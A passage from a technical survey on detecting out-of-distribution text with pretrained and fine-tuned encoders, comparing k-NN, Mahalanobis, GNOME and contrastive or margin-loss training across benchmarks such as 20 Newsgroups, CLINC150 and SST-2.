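| 20 Newsgroups → NewsCategory | 0.0% | 33.9% | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups → CLINC150 | 0.0% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 21.0% | 74.1% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| NewsCategory → its other classes | 84.5% | 46.5% | 93.9% | 46.7% |

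Fine-tuning made both detectors worse in all eight domain shifts. The other two objectives, task-adaptive pretraining and contrastive training, did little to prevent this. On RTE, k-NN missed 45.5% of the texts after task-adaptive pretraining and 39.3% after contrastive training. Changing the contrastive temperature didn't help either. In a separate test of ten values between 0.1 and 1, k-NN missed between 41% and 50% of the texts.

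On NewsCategory, fine-tuning instead raised the AUROC of k-NN from 81.6% to 92.5%, and that of the Mahalanobis distance from 55.0%, little better than chance, to 87.7%. With fine-tuned embeddings, both detectors still missed almost half of the stories from new categories.

In the published table of fine-tuned results for NewsCategory, the rows for cross-entropy and contrastive training are identical in all eight columns, which is almost certainly a copying error. An appendix lists results after each epoch, and the final AUROCs there for cross-entropy are 92.4% with k-NN and 88.7% with the Mahalanobis distance. The duplicated numbers are closer to the appendix's results for contrastive training. The error hardly affects the comparison with the pretrained encoder, but it means the table can't show which objective is better for new classes.

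The paper also gives little information about how much the results vary, since most come from a single training run. For two of the pairs, Uppaal and colleagues also report averages over three runs, but all 64 numbers match the main table to the last digit, so the averages may not be separate results.

After fine-tuning, distances still detected OOD text better than the classifier's outputs did. With RTE as the OOD data, the maximum softmax probability missed 68.4% of the examples and the energy score missed 46.9%, compared with 41.0% for k-NN and 28.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. On NewsCategory, AUROC was 84.4% for softmax, 86.6% for energy and 92.4% for k-NN.

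### The geometry behind the reversal

Uppaal and colleagues measured the angles between embeddings before fine-tuning and after one epoch of cross-entropy training.

| ID data | Encoder | Between class means | Between a text and its class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Pretrained | 1.5° | 4.3° |
| 20 Newsgroups | Fine-tuned | 91.0° | 19.6° |
| IMDB | Pretrained | 0.6° | 6.1° |
| IMDB | Fine-tuned | 87.0° | 21.8° |
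| NewsCategory | Pretrained | 3.1° | 9.2° |
| NewsCategory | Fine-tuned | 88.7° | 33.9° |

For vectors of length one, an angle θ corresponds to a distance of 2 sin(θ/2). Before fine-tuning, the means of two newsgroups are typically 0.03 apart, and a post lies 0.08 from the mean of its own group. The groups therefore overlap almost completely, and the whole dataset forms one tight cluster. After fine-tuning, the means are 1.43 apart, and a post lies 0.34 from the mean of its group. The means are then close to as far apart as they can be, because the average pairwise cosine among 20 directions can't fall below −1/19, which corresponds to an angle of 93 degrees, or a distance of 1.45.

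The pretrained encoder handles domain shift so well because newsgroup posts form a single tight cluster, and text from other sources almost always falls outside it. It fails on NewsCategory because stories from unseen categories fall inside the same cluster as the other stories. Performance probably drops more with the Mahalanobis distance than with k-NN because the Mahalanobis distance relies on the class means. When these nearly coincide, the distance to the nearest mean is about the same as the distance to the centre of all the news, which doesn't depend on the category. K-NN can still benefit if stories about the same subject lie slightly closer together.

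Fine-tuning widens the gaps between classes. A story from an unseen category shares features with several known ones, so it tends to fall between their clusters, where a detector can find it. But an image caption that happens to contain a few of the features that separate the newsgroups may end up close to one of the clusters, because the fine-tuned network responds mainly to those features.

With the fine-tuned encoders, k-NN worked best at k = 1 and remained good until k reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 posts. Beyond that, the k-th neighbour of an ordinary post belongs to a different class and is far away, so ordinary posts start to look out-of-distribution. The pretrained encoder doesn't form separate clusters, so detection stayed strong for large k as well.

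The damage also increases towards the end of the network. RoBERTa's classification head has one more layer between the embedding and the logits. When Uppaal and colleagues took the embedding after this layer instead of before it, the share of OOD texts that k-NN missed with cross-entropy training rose by three to five percentage points in every domain shift.

### More training and early stopping

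Most of the change in detection happens in the first epoch when the ID data is newsgroups or NewsCategory, but more than half of it comes later when the ID data is film reviews. The next table shows the classifier's accuracy on ID texts and the FPR95 of k-NN during cross-entropy training.

| ID → OOD | Epochs | ID accuracy | k-NN FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0 | – | 0.0% |
| | 1 | 79.1% | 33.2% |
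| | 10 | 85.8% | 41.0% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 0 | – | 21.0% |
| | 1 | 93.8% | 43.2% |
| | 10 | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| NewsCategory → its other classes | 0 | – | 84.5% |
| | 1 | 74.5% | 48.1% |
| | 10 | 89.0% | 48.9% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, ending training before detection has deteriorated too far. On film reviews, the classifier is as accurate after one epoch as after ten, but the nine extra epochs raise the share of missed OOD reviews from 43% to 74%. On newsgroups, stopping after one epoch would reduce the misses on RTE by eight points but lower the classifier's accuracy by almost seven, and the detector would still be far worse than with the pretrained encoder. For new classes, k-NN performed best after three epochs, with an FPR95 of 44.6%, while the Mahalanobis distance kept improving, from an AUROC of 82.9% after one epoch to 88.7% after ten.

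A designer can use early stopping without OOD examples, because accuracy on held-out ID texts shows when further training no longer helps the classifier. If accuracy is still rising, the designer has to decide how much of it to give up, but ID data can't show how much stopping sooner would improve detection.

Average distances can be misleading here. Detection got worse over the nine extra epochs on film reviews, even though the average gap between ID and OOD texts, measured as the difference in their angles to the nearest class mean, grew from 8.4 to 15.8 degrees. One possible reason is that a growing share of the short reviews landed inside the two clusters while the rest moved further out, which would raise both the average gap and FPR95.

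The training method may also matter. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that much larger models lose less of their ability to detect OOD text when they are trained to write out the class name than when they are trained to feed their embedding to a new classification layer.

Another option is linear probing, which trains only the classification layer and leaves the encoder unchanged. This preserves the pretrained embedding, but the classifier is less accurate. On newsgroups, the best version reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of training the whole network.

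### Which features disappear

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same reversal with a more balanced set of tests, made up of four domain shifts and four new-class shifts. They again used RoBERTa-base, and they averaged results over five random seeds. Their k-NN score is the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. Their error measure, FAR95, is the share of OOD texts missed, the same as FPR95 in the tables above.

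| ID → OOD | Average length, ID / OOD | k-NN FPR95, pretrained | k-NN FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) → long ones (IMDB) | 19 / 230 | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Long film reviews → short ones | 230 / 19 | 1.5% | 56.8% |
| Tweets → Wikipedia comments | 17 / 68 | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Wikipedia comments → tweets | 68 / 17 | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| NewsCategory → new classes | 30 / 29 | 84.6% | 56.5% |
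| AG News → new classes | 23 / 21 | 81.9% | 60.6% |
| ROSTD → unknown requests | 7 / 7 | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| CLINC150 → out-of-scope requests | 8 / 9 | 70.7% | 13.5% |

The tweets and Wikipedia comments come from datasets for detecting toxic language, and ROSTD, like CLINC150, consists of requests to a digital assistant. On average, fine-tuning raised the share of missed texts from 28.7% to 81.0% in the domain shifts and lowered it from 63.9% to 32.8% in the new-class shifts. The same pattern appeared with BERT and a larger version of RoBERTa.

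Chen and colleagues used probing tests to find out what fine-tuning removes. They froze the encoder at several stages of its fine-tuning on short film reviews and trained a small classifier to predict a property of a sentence from its embedding. One probe predicted sentence length, and another predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither property has much to do with whether a review is positive. If a probe becomes less accurate, the embedding has lost information about that property or no longer holds it in an accessible form.

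As fine-tuning continued, both probes became less accurate, and so did the detection of long reviews as OOD. Many things change steadily while a network trains, so two measures declining together is weak evidence that one decline causes the other. A causal link is more plausible for length, because length so obviously separates reviews of about 19 tokens from reviews of about 230.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether preventing the loss restores detection. They tried three ways of keeping the encoder closer to its pretrained state and measured detection with the Mahalanobis distance.

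| Training | FPR95, domain shifts | FPR95, new-class shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam, an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Learning rate ten times higher for the classification layer | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Classification layer first, then the whole network | 60.3% | 41.6% |

All three methods improved the detection of domain shift, which supports the explanation, but none detected it nearly as well as the pretrained encoder. Training the classification layer first gave the largest improvement, but it was also the only method that made new classes harder to detect.

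Changing how tokens are pooled is a simpler way to help the pretrained encoder detect new classes. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all tokens in the last layer instead of using the special token at the start, the share of new-class texts that the Mahalanobis distance missed fell from 70.7% to 56.4%. Including the first layer in the average reduced it to 47.5%. Domain-shift detection became about six points worse in both cases. Uppaal and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two ways of pooling tokens, but they compared them only on domain shifts that the encoder already detected almost perfectly.

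### Using both encoders

Since nobody knows in advance which kind of OOD text will arrive, Chen and colleagues combined the two encoders in a score called GNOME. It computes the Mahalanobis distance d once with the pretrained encoder and once with the fine-tuned one, standardises each distance, and takes the average:

s(x) = ½ [ (d_pre(x) − μ_pre)/σ_pre + (d_ft(x) − μ_ft)/σ_ft ].

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out ID texts, so the method needs no OOD data. Standardising matters because the two encoders may produce distances on very different scales. Suppose that, for ordinary questions to a bank, the pretrained distances have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fine-tuned distances have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.

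| Text | Pretrained distance | Fine-tuned distance | Plain average | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unusual bank question | 3 | 30 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Question with an unseen intent | 3.2 | 60 | 31.6 | 2.2 |
| Film review | 5 | 25 | 15 | 2.25 |

The fine-tuned distances dominate the plain average, so it ranks the film review as more familiar than the bank question. With GNOME, a threshold of 1.5 flags both OOD texts and accepts the bank question.

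Over the eight pairs, GNOME missed 36.5% of OOD texts. The best detector with a single encoder, which uses the margin-based training described in the next section, missed 44.6%. Much of the benefit comes from including the pretrained encoder rather than from running two networks. When Chen and colleagues summed the Mahalanobis scores of five separately fine-tuned encoders, the combination still missed 55.4%.

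GNOME is a compromise between its two parts. In domain shifts it missed 36.9% of OOD texts, compared with 29.9% for the pretrained Mahalanobis distance alone, and in new-class shifts it missed 36.1%, compared with 33.9% for the fine-tuned one. Averaging causes some of this loss, since a text with a large distance under one encoder and an ordinary distance under the other gets only a moderate score. Taking the larger of the two standardised distances did slightly worse, missing 38.3% and 37.9%. The larger value also rises whenever either encoder gives an ID text an unusually large distance, so the threshold has to rise as well. Joining or averaging the embeddings before computing any distance raised the share of missed new-class texts by more than 20 points.

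Yang and colleagues use the two encoders in sequence. A k-NN detector on pretrained embeddings first rejects inputs from outside the domain, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training data. A second detector, on fine-tuned embeddings, then checks the remaining inputs for new classes. The designer can set the two thresholds separately, but the false alarms add up. If the first stage wrongly rejects 1% of ID texts and the second wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, together they wrongly reject almost 6%.

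A third way to compare the pretrained and fine-tuned models is to use the probabilities that a generative language model assigns to text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides a text's probability under the pretrained model by its probability under the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning makes ID text more probable, so a high ratio suggests that a text is OOD. The ratio also cancels some of the effects that make a text improbable under both models, such as rare words.

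All of these methods require two network passes per text. A bank that already runs a fine-tuned classifier can add a second model the size of RoBERTa-base with a modest increase in computation, and the classifier keeps its full accuracy.

### How much is length or format?

An FPR95 of 0% may mean that the test is too easy. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens in the version used by Chen and colleagues, while Multi30K captions average 13 and RTE sentence pairs average 48, so a program that only counted words could separate many of these texts. Posts may also contain e-mail addresses, quoted replies and signatures, which would be just as easy to recognise.

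Chen and colleagues did not set out to test this, but some of their results are relevant. They used five collections of short texts, with average lengths between 10 and 48 tokens, as OOD data for two ID datasets, and each ID dataset also served as OOD data for the other. With newsgroup posts as ID, both pretrained detectors missed 0.01% of OOD texts on average. With short film reviews as ID, which average 19 tokens, k-NN missed 41.6% and the Mahalanobis distance 35.8%. The encoder and most of the OOD texts were the same, so the near-perfect results depend heavily on the choice of newsgroups as ID data. Length is an obvious possible explanation, but newsgroup posts also differ from the short texts in format and subject.

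Length can't be the whole explanation. Long film reviews average 230 tokens, not far from the 289 of newsgroup posts, and Uppaal and colleagues cut off every text at 256 tokens. Their pretrained k-NN detector still missed only 1.9% of the reviews. In ROSTD, the known and unknown requests both average seven tokens, and the pretrained encoder missed 18.5% of the unknown ones, a far smaller share than in the other new-class shifts. The encoder must be separating these texts by something other than length, whether subject, style or format.

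A difference in average length doesn't guarantee detection either. Wikipedia comments are four times as long as tweets on average, but with the comments as ID data, the pretrained k-NN detector missed 80.0% of the tweets. Comments probably vary so much in length and style that many resemble a tweet. With the more uniform tweets as ID data, the detector missed 33.1% of the comments.

Other methods also detect large shifts much more easily than small ones. In simulations from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, methods that estimate the probability of a text had trouble detecting small shifts when the ID and OOD data mostly overlapped. A test on two datasets that hardly overlap can't measure how well a detector works when they mostly overlap.

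Researchers could measure the problem by including a detector that uses only surface features. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) does this for the related task of telling human writing from machine writing, with a probe that uses no word content. On three subsets of arXiv papers, four features alone reached an AUROC between 94.3% and 99.7%, so a detector could do well there without using the words. On two collections of abstracts, formatting was almost useless, with an AUROC of 52% to 55%, but a classifier based on which words each abstract used separated the classes almost perfectly. Length, which the paper says is often suspected first, was a problem in only two collections.

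Neither Uppaal and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included a baseline of this kind. For the OOD pairs above, it would be easy to score each text by how unusual its length is, or to compare only texts of similar length. Without such a check, the 0% result on newsgroups is good evidence that pretrained embeddings can separate very different collections of text, but weak evidence that they would work for a bank's chatbot, where questions about mortgages and football are both likely to be one short sentence. The tests with short film reviews as ID data are closer to the chatbot case, and in those tests the pretrained encoder missed more than a third of the OOD texts.

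### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) revisited whether fine-tuning is necessary. They averaged the token vectors of a pretrained model and measured the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean, without labels. The table compares their AUROCs with the best result from a 2021 study that adapted BERT to the ID texts, also without class labels. The SST test uses text from other collections as OOD data.

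| Encoder | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| BERT, adapted to the ID texts | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 90.3% | 95.1% |

The pretrained BERT encoder again did well on text from other collections and less well on CLINC150. Qwen3-4B, a much larger language model, closed part of that gap. Barkley and colleagues conclude that strong pretrained models can match or beat methods that use fine-tuning and labels, but their comparison doesn't establish this for text. They compared a large model from 2025 with an adapted model from 2018, BERT, but did not fine-tune the large model or use class labels to adapt BERT. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the labels of CLINC150 and reached an AUROC of 97.5% with k-NN, well above the 90.3% for pretrained Qwen3-4B, although the two set-ups may differ in detail.

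Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that, on images also, pretrained embeddings were better for detecting other domains and fine-tuned embeddings were better for detecting new classes. They used ID datasets that each cover a single domain, such as medical scans or satellite pictures. A k-NN detector with a pretrained encoder missed 0.9% of images from other domains and 79.7% of images from new classes in the same domain. A pretrained network that they had fine-tuned on the labels missed 38.9% of the images from other domains and 61.8% of those from new classes.

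Newer benchmarks are beginning to vary the distance between ID and OOD text. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a tool for building text classifiers, uses four grades of OOD text: unseen classes from the same broad category as the known ones, unseen classes from other categories, text from another dataset, and meaningless strings of characters. Reporting the results for each grade separately shows where a detector starts to fail. If one detector catches 50%, 60%, 100% and 100% of the four grades and another catches 80%, 80%, 75% and 75%, both average 77.5%, but a bank worried about unseen intents should choose the second, which catches more of them.

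## Embeddings trained with a margin-based contrastive loss

Contrastive training with class labels acts directly on the distances between embeddings, whereas cross-entropy training changes them only as a side effect of separating the classes. Zhou and colleagues applied contrastive training to OOD detection in text in 2021. They had no OOD texts to train on, so for each known class they used texts from the other known classes as stand-ins. They hypothesised that an encoder trained to separate texts about lost cards from texts about failed top-ups would also learn features that keep unfamiliar text away from both.

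### Why the supervised contrastive loss fades

In the supervised contrastive loss from the previous section, the numerator of the fraction inside the logarithm is exp(s_p/τ), where s_p is the similarity to a text of the same class and τ is the temperature. The denominator sums the same exponential over all the other texts in the batch.

The slope of the loss with respect to s_n, the similarity to a text n of another class, measures how strongly training pushes that text away. The slope equals w_n/τ, where w_n is the text's share of the denominator. The table uses s_p = 0.9, τ = 0.3 (the value Zhou and colleagues chose) and a single text from another class.

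| Similarity to the other-class text | Share of the denominator | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 1% | 0.03 |

The pull between the two texts of the same class weakens at the same rate. In the last row it is also 0.03, even though the texts are still 26 degrees apart.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) presents the fading as an advantage, because training then concentrates on hard examples. That makes sense for a classifier, which gains little from pushing apart classes it already separates. Zhou and colleagues see it as a drawback for OOD detection, where extra space between classes and tighter clusters may still help.

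Another weakness, which *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out, is that the loss partly treats texts of the same class as texts to push away, because its denominator includes all of them. Suppose a text has similarities of 0.95 and 0.6 to two others of its class, and all other classes are far away. At τ = 0.3, the two texts make up 76% and 24% of the denominator. The loss is lowest when these shares are equal, so it pushes the closer text away.

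### The margin loss

Zhou and colleagues replaced the similarities with squared Euclidean distances between unnormalised embeddings. For a batch of M texts with embeddings of d numbers, the loss is

L_pos = Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_p ‖h_i − h_p‖²

L_neg = Σ_i (1/|N(i)|) Σ_n max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²)

L_margin = (L_pos + L_neg) / (dM).

P(i) contains the other texts of the same class as text i, and N(i) contains the texts of different classes. The first sum penalises the distance between any two texts of the same class, while the second penalises two texts of different classes only if their squared distance is below the margin ξ.

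A fixed margin would be hard to choose without OOD examples, so the method sets the margin ξ to the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. The loss therefore penalises any two texts from different classes that are closer together than the most distant pair from the same class.

If a batch has one-dimensional embeddings, with class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 2 and 4, the largest squared distance within a class is (4 − 2)² = 4, so the margin is 4.

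| Pair | Classes | Squared distance | Contribution to the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Same | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 and 4 | Same | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 1 and 2 | Different | 1 | 3/2 + 3/2 = 3 |
| 0 and 2 | Different | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | Different | 9 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | Different | 16 | 0 |

The formula counts each pair twice, once for each text in it. The pair at 1 and 2 falls short of the margin by 3. The formula halves this shortfall because each text has two texts from the other class, so the pair adds 2 × 3/2 = 3. The loss is (10 + 3)/4 = 3.25.

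Suppose training moves class A to 0 and 0.5 and class B to 3 and 4. The margin shrinks to 1, every pair of texts from different classes is farther apart than that, and the loss is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The loss no longer pushes the classes apart, but it continues to pull each class together until all its texts coincide. This continued pull is probably its more important difference from the supervised contrastive loss, and Zhou and colleagues also attribute their results to more compact classes.

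The margin loss can't work alone. If the encoder placed every text at the same point, all distances and the margin would be zero, and so would the loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore minimise

L = L_ce + λ L_margin,

where L_ce is the cross-entropy loss, which is high if the classes coincide. They set λ to 2 for RoBERTa and 0.2 for BERT, based on the contrastive loss and classification performance on held-out ID texts, so the choice needed no OOD data.

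### The results of 2021

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the encoder in the previous section, on four ID datasets: SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10. TREC-10 has about 6,000 questions, sorted into six classes by the type of answer they ask for. The OOD texts came from datasets for other tasks, so these are domain shifts. The table shows FPR95, the share of OOD texts missed, averaged over the four ID datasets and five random seeds. The cosine score is one minus the similarity to the closest held-out ID text, which makes it a nearest-neighbour score on normalised vectors.

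| Score | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 35.0% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Energy | 34.7% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Cosine | 9.7% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 10.5% | 1.7% |

The margin loss reduced misses with every score, and the supervised contrastive loss increased them. Neither noticeably changed the classifier's accuracy. The margin loss also improved detection with the three other encoders tested. With RoBERTa-base, for example, it reduced the share of OOD texts that the Mahalanobis distance missed from 9.3% to 2.0%.

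About four-fifths of the average improvement with the Mahalanobis distance comes from one ID dataset, the short film reviews of SST-2.

| ID data | Cross-entropy only | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| IMDB | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| TREC-10 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.3% | 6.0% |

On newsgroups, the margin loss clearly improved detection on two of the seven OOD datasets, RTE and a set of sentences from a translation benchmark, but made it slightly worse on four others.

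The comparison also lacks a pretrained encoder without fine-tuning. When Uppaal and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base this way with newsgroups as the ID data, it caught nearly all the OOD texts, so a margin loss that leaves 6.0% undetected may only be recovering some of the detection performance lost in fine-tuning. The case for the margin loss is stronger on SST-2, where Chen and colleagues found that the pretrained encoder missed over a third of OOD texts, although they used the smaller RoBERTa and a somewhat different set of OOD texts.

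### New classes remain difficult

Zhou and colleagues also tested a new-class shift by holding out one randomly chosen class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups. They averaged the results over five trials.

| Score and training | TREC-10 AUROC | TREC-10 FPR95 | Newsgroups AUROC | Newsgroups FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 73.7% | 56.5% | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| Softmax, with margin loss | 64.1% | 66.4% | 74.6% | 82.0% |
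| Mahalanobis, cross-entropy | 75.5% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 74.1% |
| Mahalanobis, with margin loss | 76.6% | 61.3% | 78.5% | 72.7% |

No method reached an AUROC of 80%. With the Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss raised AUROC by only about a point and increased the misses on TREC-10. These results reflect a weakness in using known classes as stand-ins for OOD text. The encoder learns which features separate the known classes, but a new class may differ from them in some other feature. For instance, a post from an unseen hardware group has much in common with posts from a known one, so training that pulls the known group together may also pull in the new post.

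Later results on intents are better, but little of the improvement comes from contrastive training. In *One Stone, Four Birds*, Wang and Mine (2024) held out about a quarter of the intents in three datasets and compared cross-entropy with supervised contrastive training, using Mahalanobis distance for both. Contrastive training raised AUROC from 95.6% to 96.2% on CLINC150, from 92.7% to 93.4% on Banking77, and from 96.6% to 97.4% on SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant. For both methods, they stopped training when AUROC peaked on validation data that included OOD examples, which probably inflated the scores somewhat.

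### The conflict between Mahalanobis and k-NN

In 2023, Uppaal and colleagues included the margin loss as a baseline in their tests on newsgroups. The outcome depended heavily on the score.

| OOD data | FPR95, k-NN | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| MNLI | 71.8% | 22.4% |
| RTE | 59.4% | 31.2% |
| IMDB | 26.1% | 14.4% |
| Multi30K | 85.1% | 0.5% |
| NewsCategory | 76.5% | 38.3% |
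| CLINC150 | 38.8% | 0.5% |
| Average | 61.3% | 15.5% |

With ordinary cross-entropy training, the averages were 28.1% for k-NN and 19.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. The margin loss slightly improved one detector but more than doubled the misses of the other.

The AUROCs show that k-NN failed narrowly. On SST-2 it had an AUROC of 93.5% despite missing 71.3% of the sentences, so the missed sentences must, on average, have scored higher than 91% to 93% of newsgroup posts. Most OOD sentences therefore looked less familiar than a typical post, but more than 5% of the posts looked even less familiar, which pushed the threshold too high. A threshold that accepted only 90% of the posts might have caught many more of the sentences.

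Uppaal and colleagues did not investigate why this happened, so the explanations below are inferences. An obvious one is that k-NN divides each vector by its length before measuring distances, while the margin loss and the Mahalanobis distance use unnormalised vectors. If a class is centred on (3, 0) and an OOD text is at (0.5, 0), the distance between them is 2.5 before normalisation and zero after it.

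Two results from 2021 suggest that normalisation is not the whole explanation. The cosine score of Zhou and colleagues also ignores vector length, yet with newsgroups as ID data and the margin loss, it missed only 2.6% of SST-2 sentences. When they trained with a version of the margin loss that used cosine distance, the score's average miss rate was 5.3%, slightly higher than the 3.9% with the Euclidean version. It should have been lower if the mismatch between loss and score were the problem.

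The choice of reference texts may matter more. Zhou and colleagues compared each input with held-out ID texts, while Uppaal and colleagues used the training split as their ID data. An encoder fine-tuned for ten epochs places nearly all its training texts in the right cluster, so an unusual new post that lands between clusters has no close neighbour among the training texts and gets a high k-NN distance. Some held-out texts will also land between clusters, so the post may have a close neighbour among them. This would explain the tail of strange-looking newsgroup posts.

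It would also help explain why the Mahalanobis distance did better, since that distance gives less weight to directions in which the ID data vary more. If the stray posts mostly vary along directions that connect the classes, they can score lower than OOD sentences that differ in directions where the posts hardly vary.

The two experiments also differed in where they took the embedding. Zhou and colleagues took it from directly before the final classification layer, and Uppaal and colleagues took it from one layer earlier. If the loss acted on the later layer, embeddings from the earlier one may have been less compact.

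Batch size is another possible factor. Zhou and colleagues used batches of 32 texts, whereas Uppaal and colleagues list a batch size of 4. With 20 equally common classes, 73% of batches of four contain no two texts of the same class, so there is no within-class distance from which to calculate the margin. If Uppaal and colleagues used this batch size for the margin loss, most batches would have provided little more than cross-entropy training. That would weaken the effect of the loss, but it doesn't explain why k-NN did so much worse than with cross-entropy alone. The small batches may, however, be one reason their supervised contrastive results were so close to those for cross-entropy.

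All seven rows in the table probably depend on a single trained encoder, so they aren't seven independent failures. A direct test would be to train several encoders with the margin loss and run both scores on each, with and without normalisation, first with training texts as the reference and then with held-out texts.

### Pulling together only the nearest neighbours

Another objection to the margin loss is that compact classes can make OOD texts harder to detect. *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification* (Zhou, Liu and Qiu, 2022) distinguishes OOD intents that lie between known classes from those surrounded by examples of a single class. For example, a "card problems" class might consist of questions about lost cards and damaged cards, with an unsupported question about card designs in between. Training that merges the two groups is likely to draw the unsupported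 question into the merged cluster.

Their loss pulls each text only towards its k nearest neighbours within the class:

−(1/k) Σ_j log( exp(z_i · z_j/τ) / (exp(z_i · z_j/τ) + Σ exp(z_i · z_n/τ)) ).

The outer sum runs over the k neighbours j, and the inner sum runs over texts n from other classes. More distant texts of the same class don't appear in the formula, so the two groups of card questions can stay apart. The loss also has no direct effect on these distant texts, which avoids the problem of pushing away texts of the same class. The paper's analysis splits the loss into two terms, one that pushes them away and one that pulls them back by the same amount.

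A batch of 16 or 32 texts is too small to provide useful neighbours, so Zhou, Liu and Qiu keep a queue of 6,500 to 8,000 earlier embeddings. These come from a second copy of the encoder whose weights change slowly, which keeps old and new embeddings comparable. They train on a weighted sum of the contrastive loss and cross-entropy, and detect OOD texts with the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours.

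The table gives the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for OOD requests. Both columns use LOF, so only the training differs.

| ID data | Supervised contrastive | Nearest neighbours only |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 70.1% | 76.4% |
| Banking77, 25% of intents known | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Banking77, 50% known | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| Banking77, 75% known | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| StackOverflow questions, 25% of topics known | 84.5% | 92.7% |
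| StackOverflow questions, 50% known | 85.0% | 88.4% |
| StackOverflow questions, 75% known | 71.7% | 74.2% |

The new method scored best in every setting, but part of the improvement may come from the queue, which also supplies many more texts from other classes to contrast with. Zhou, Liu and Qiu suggest this as a reason for the improvement on CLINC150. When they varied k between about 20 and 80, the F1 score rose and then fell, as they had predicted, but it changed by only about a point. If leaving out distant texts of the same class were the main reason for the improvement, k should have a larger effect.

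They also questioned whether contrastive training produces the Gaussian classes that the Mahalanobis distance assumes. They tested the coordinates of supervised contrastive embeddings one at a time for normality, keeping only the 128 best-fitting coordinates for each class. On average, 57% of these passed on CLINC150 and 21% on StackOverflow, so the shares across all coordinates are probably lower. The strong Mahalanobis results above show that the distance can still work when the assumption is false.

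Mou, He and colleagues (2022) used a similar loss in *Watch the Neighbors* for a related task, sorting OOD requests into new intents. They also wanted to preserve variety within the known classes, because an encoder that fits those classes too closely is less useful for grouping new ones.

### Training without labels

All of these losses require class labels, which a bank may not have for its stored questions. In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without any In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels with clusters learned together with the encoder.

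1. Give each text a share in every cluster, proportional to 1/(1 + its squared distance to the cluster centre). With squared distances of 1 and 4, the shares are 71% and 29%.
2. Square the shares, divide each by the total weight of its cluster, and rescale them to add up to one. For clusters of equal weight, this gives 86% and 14%.
3. Train the encoder and the centres to bring the original shares closer to the sharper ones, so that texts move towards the cluster they already favour.

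At the same time, a contrastive loss pulls together two embeddings of the same sentence and pushes the embeddings of other sentences away. The two embeddings differ because dropout randomly switches off some of the encoder's units on each pass. After training, the detector fits a single Gaussian to all the ID embeddings, which gives a Mahalanobis distance without using class labels.

The next table shows AUROCs. The first column gives the better of the results from DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and the much larger RoBERTa-large. The other columns use only DistilBERT. The OOD texts come from held-out classes, except in ROSTD, which has its own OOD requests.

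| ID data | No training on ID texts | Clustering and contrastive loss, no labels | Fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| SNIPS | 94.1% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| StackOverflow | 73.1% | 83.7% | 92.0% |
| Search snippets | 82.9% | 94.7% | 95.1% |

Training without labels gave an AUROC within half a point of training with them on three of the four datasets, but on StackOverflow labels added eight points. Removing the clustering loss reduced AUROC on StackOverflow to 71.0%, and removing the contrastive loss reduced it to 50.8%, about chance.

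The best number of clusters was often close to the number of classes, but for the search snippets, which had only six ID classes, it was 30. Jin and colleagues conclude that the method learns the distribution of the ID texts rather than rediscovering the labels. They, too, chose the number of clusters using validation data that included OOD texts.

### Class prototypes

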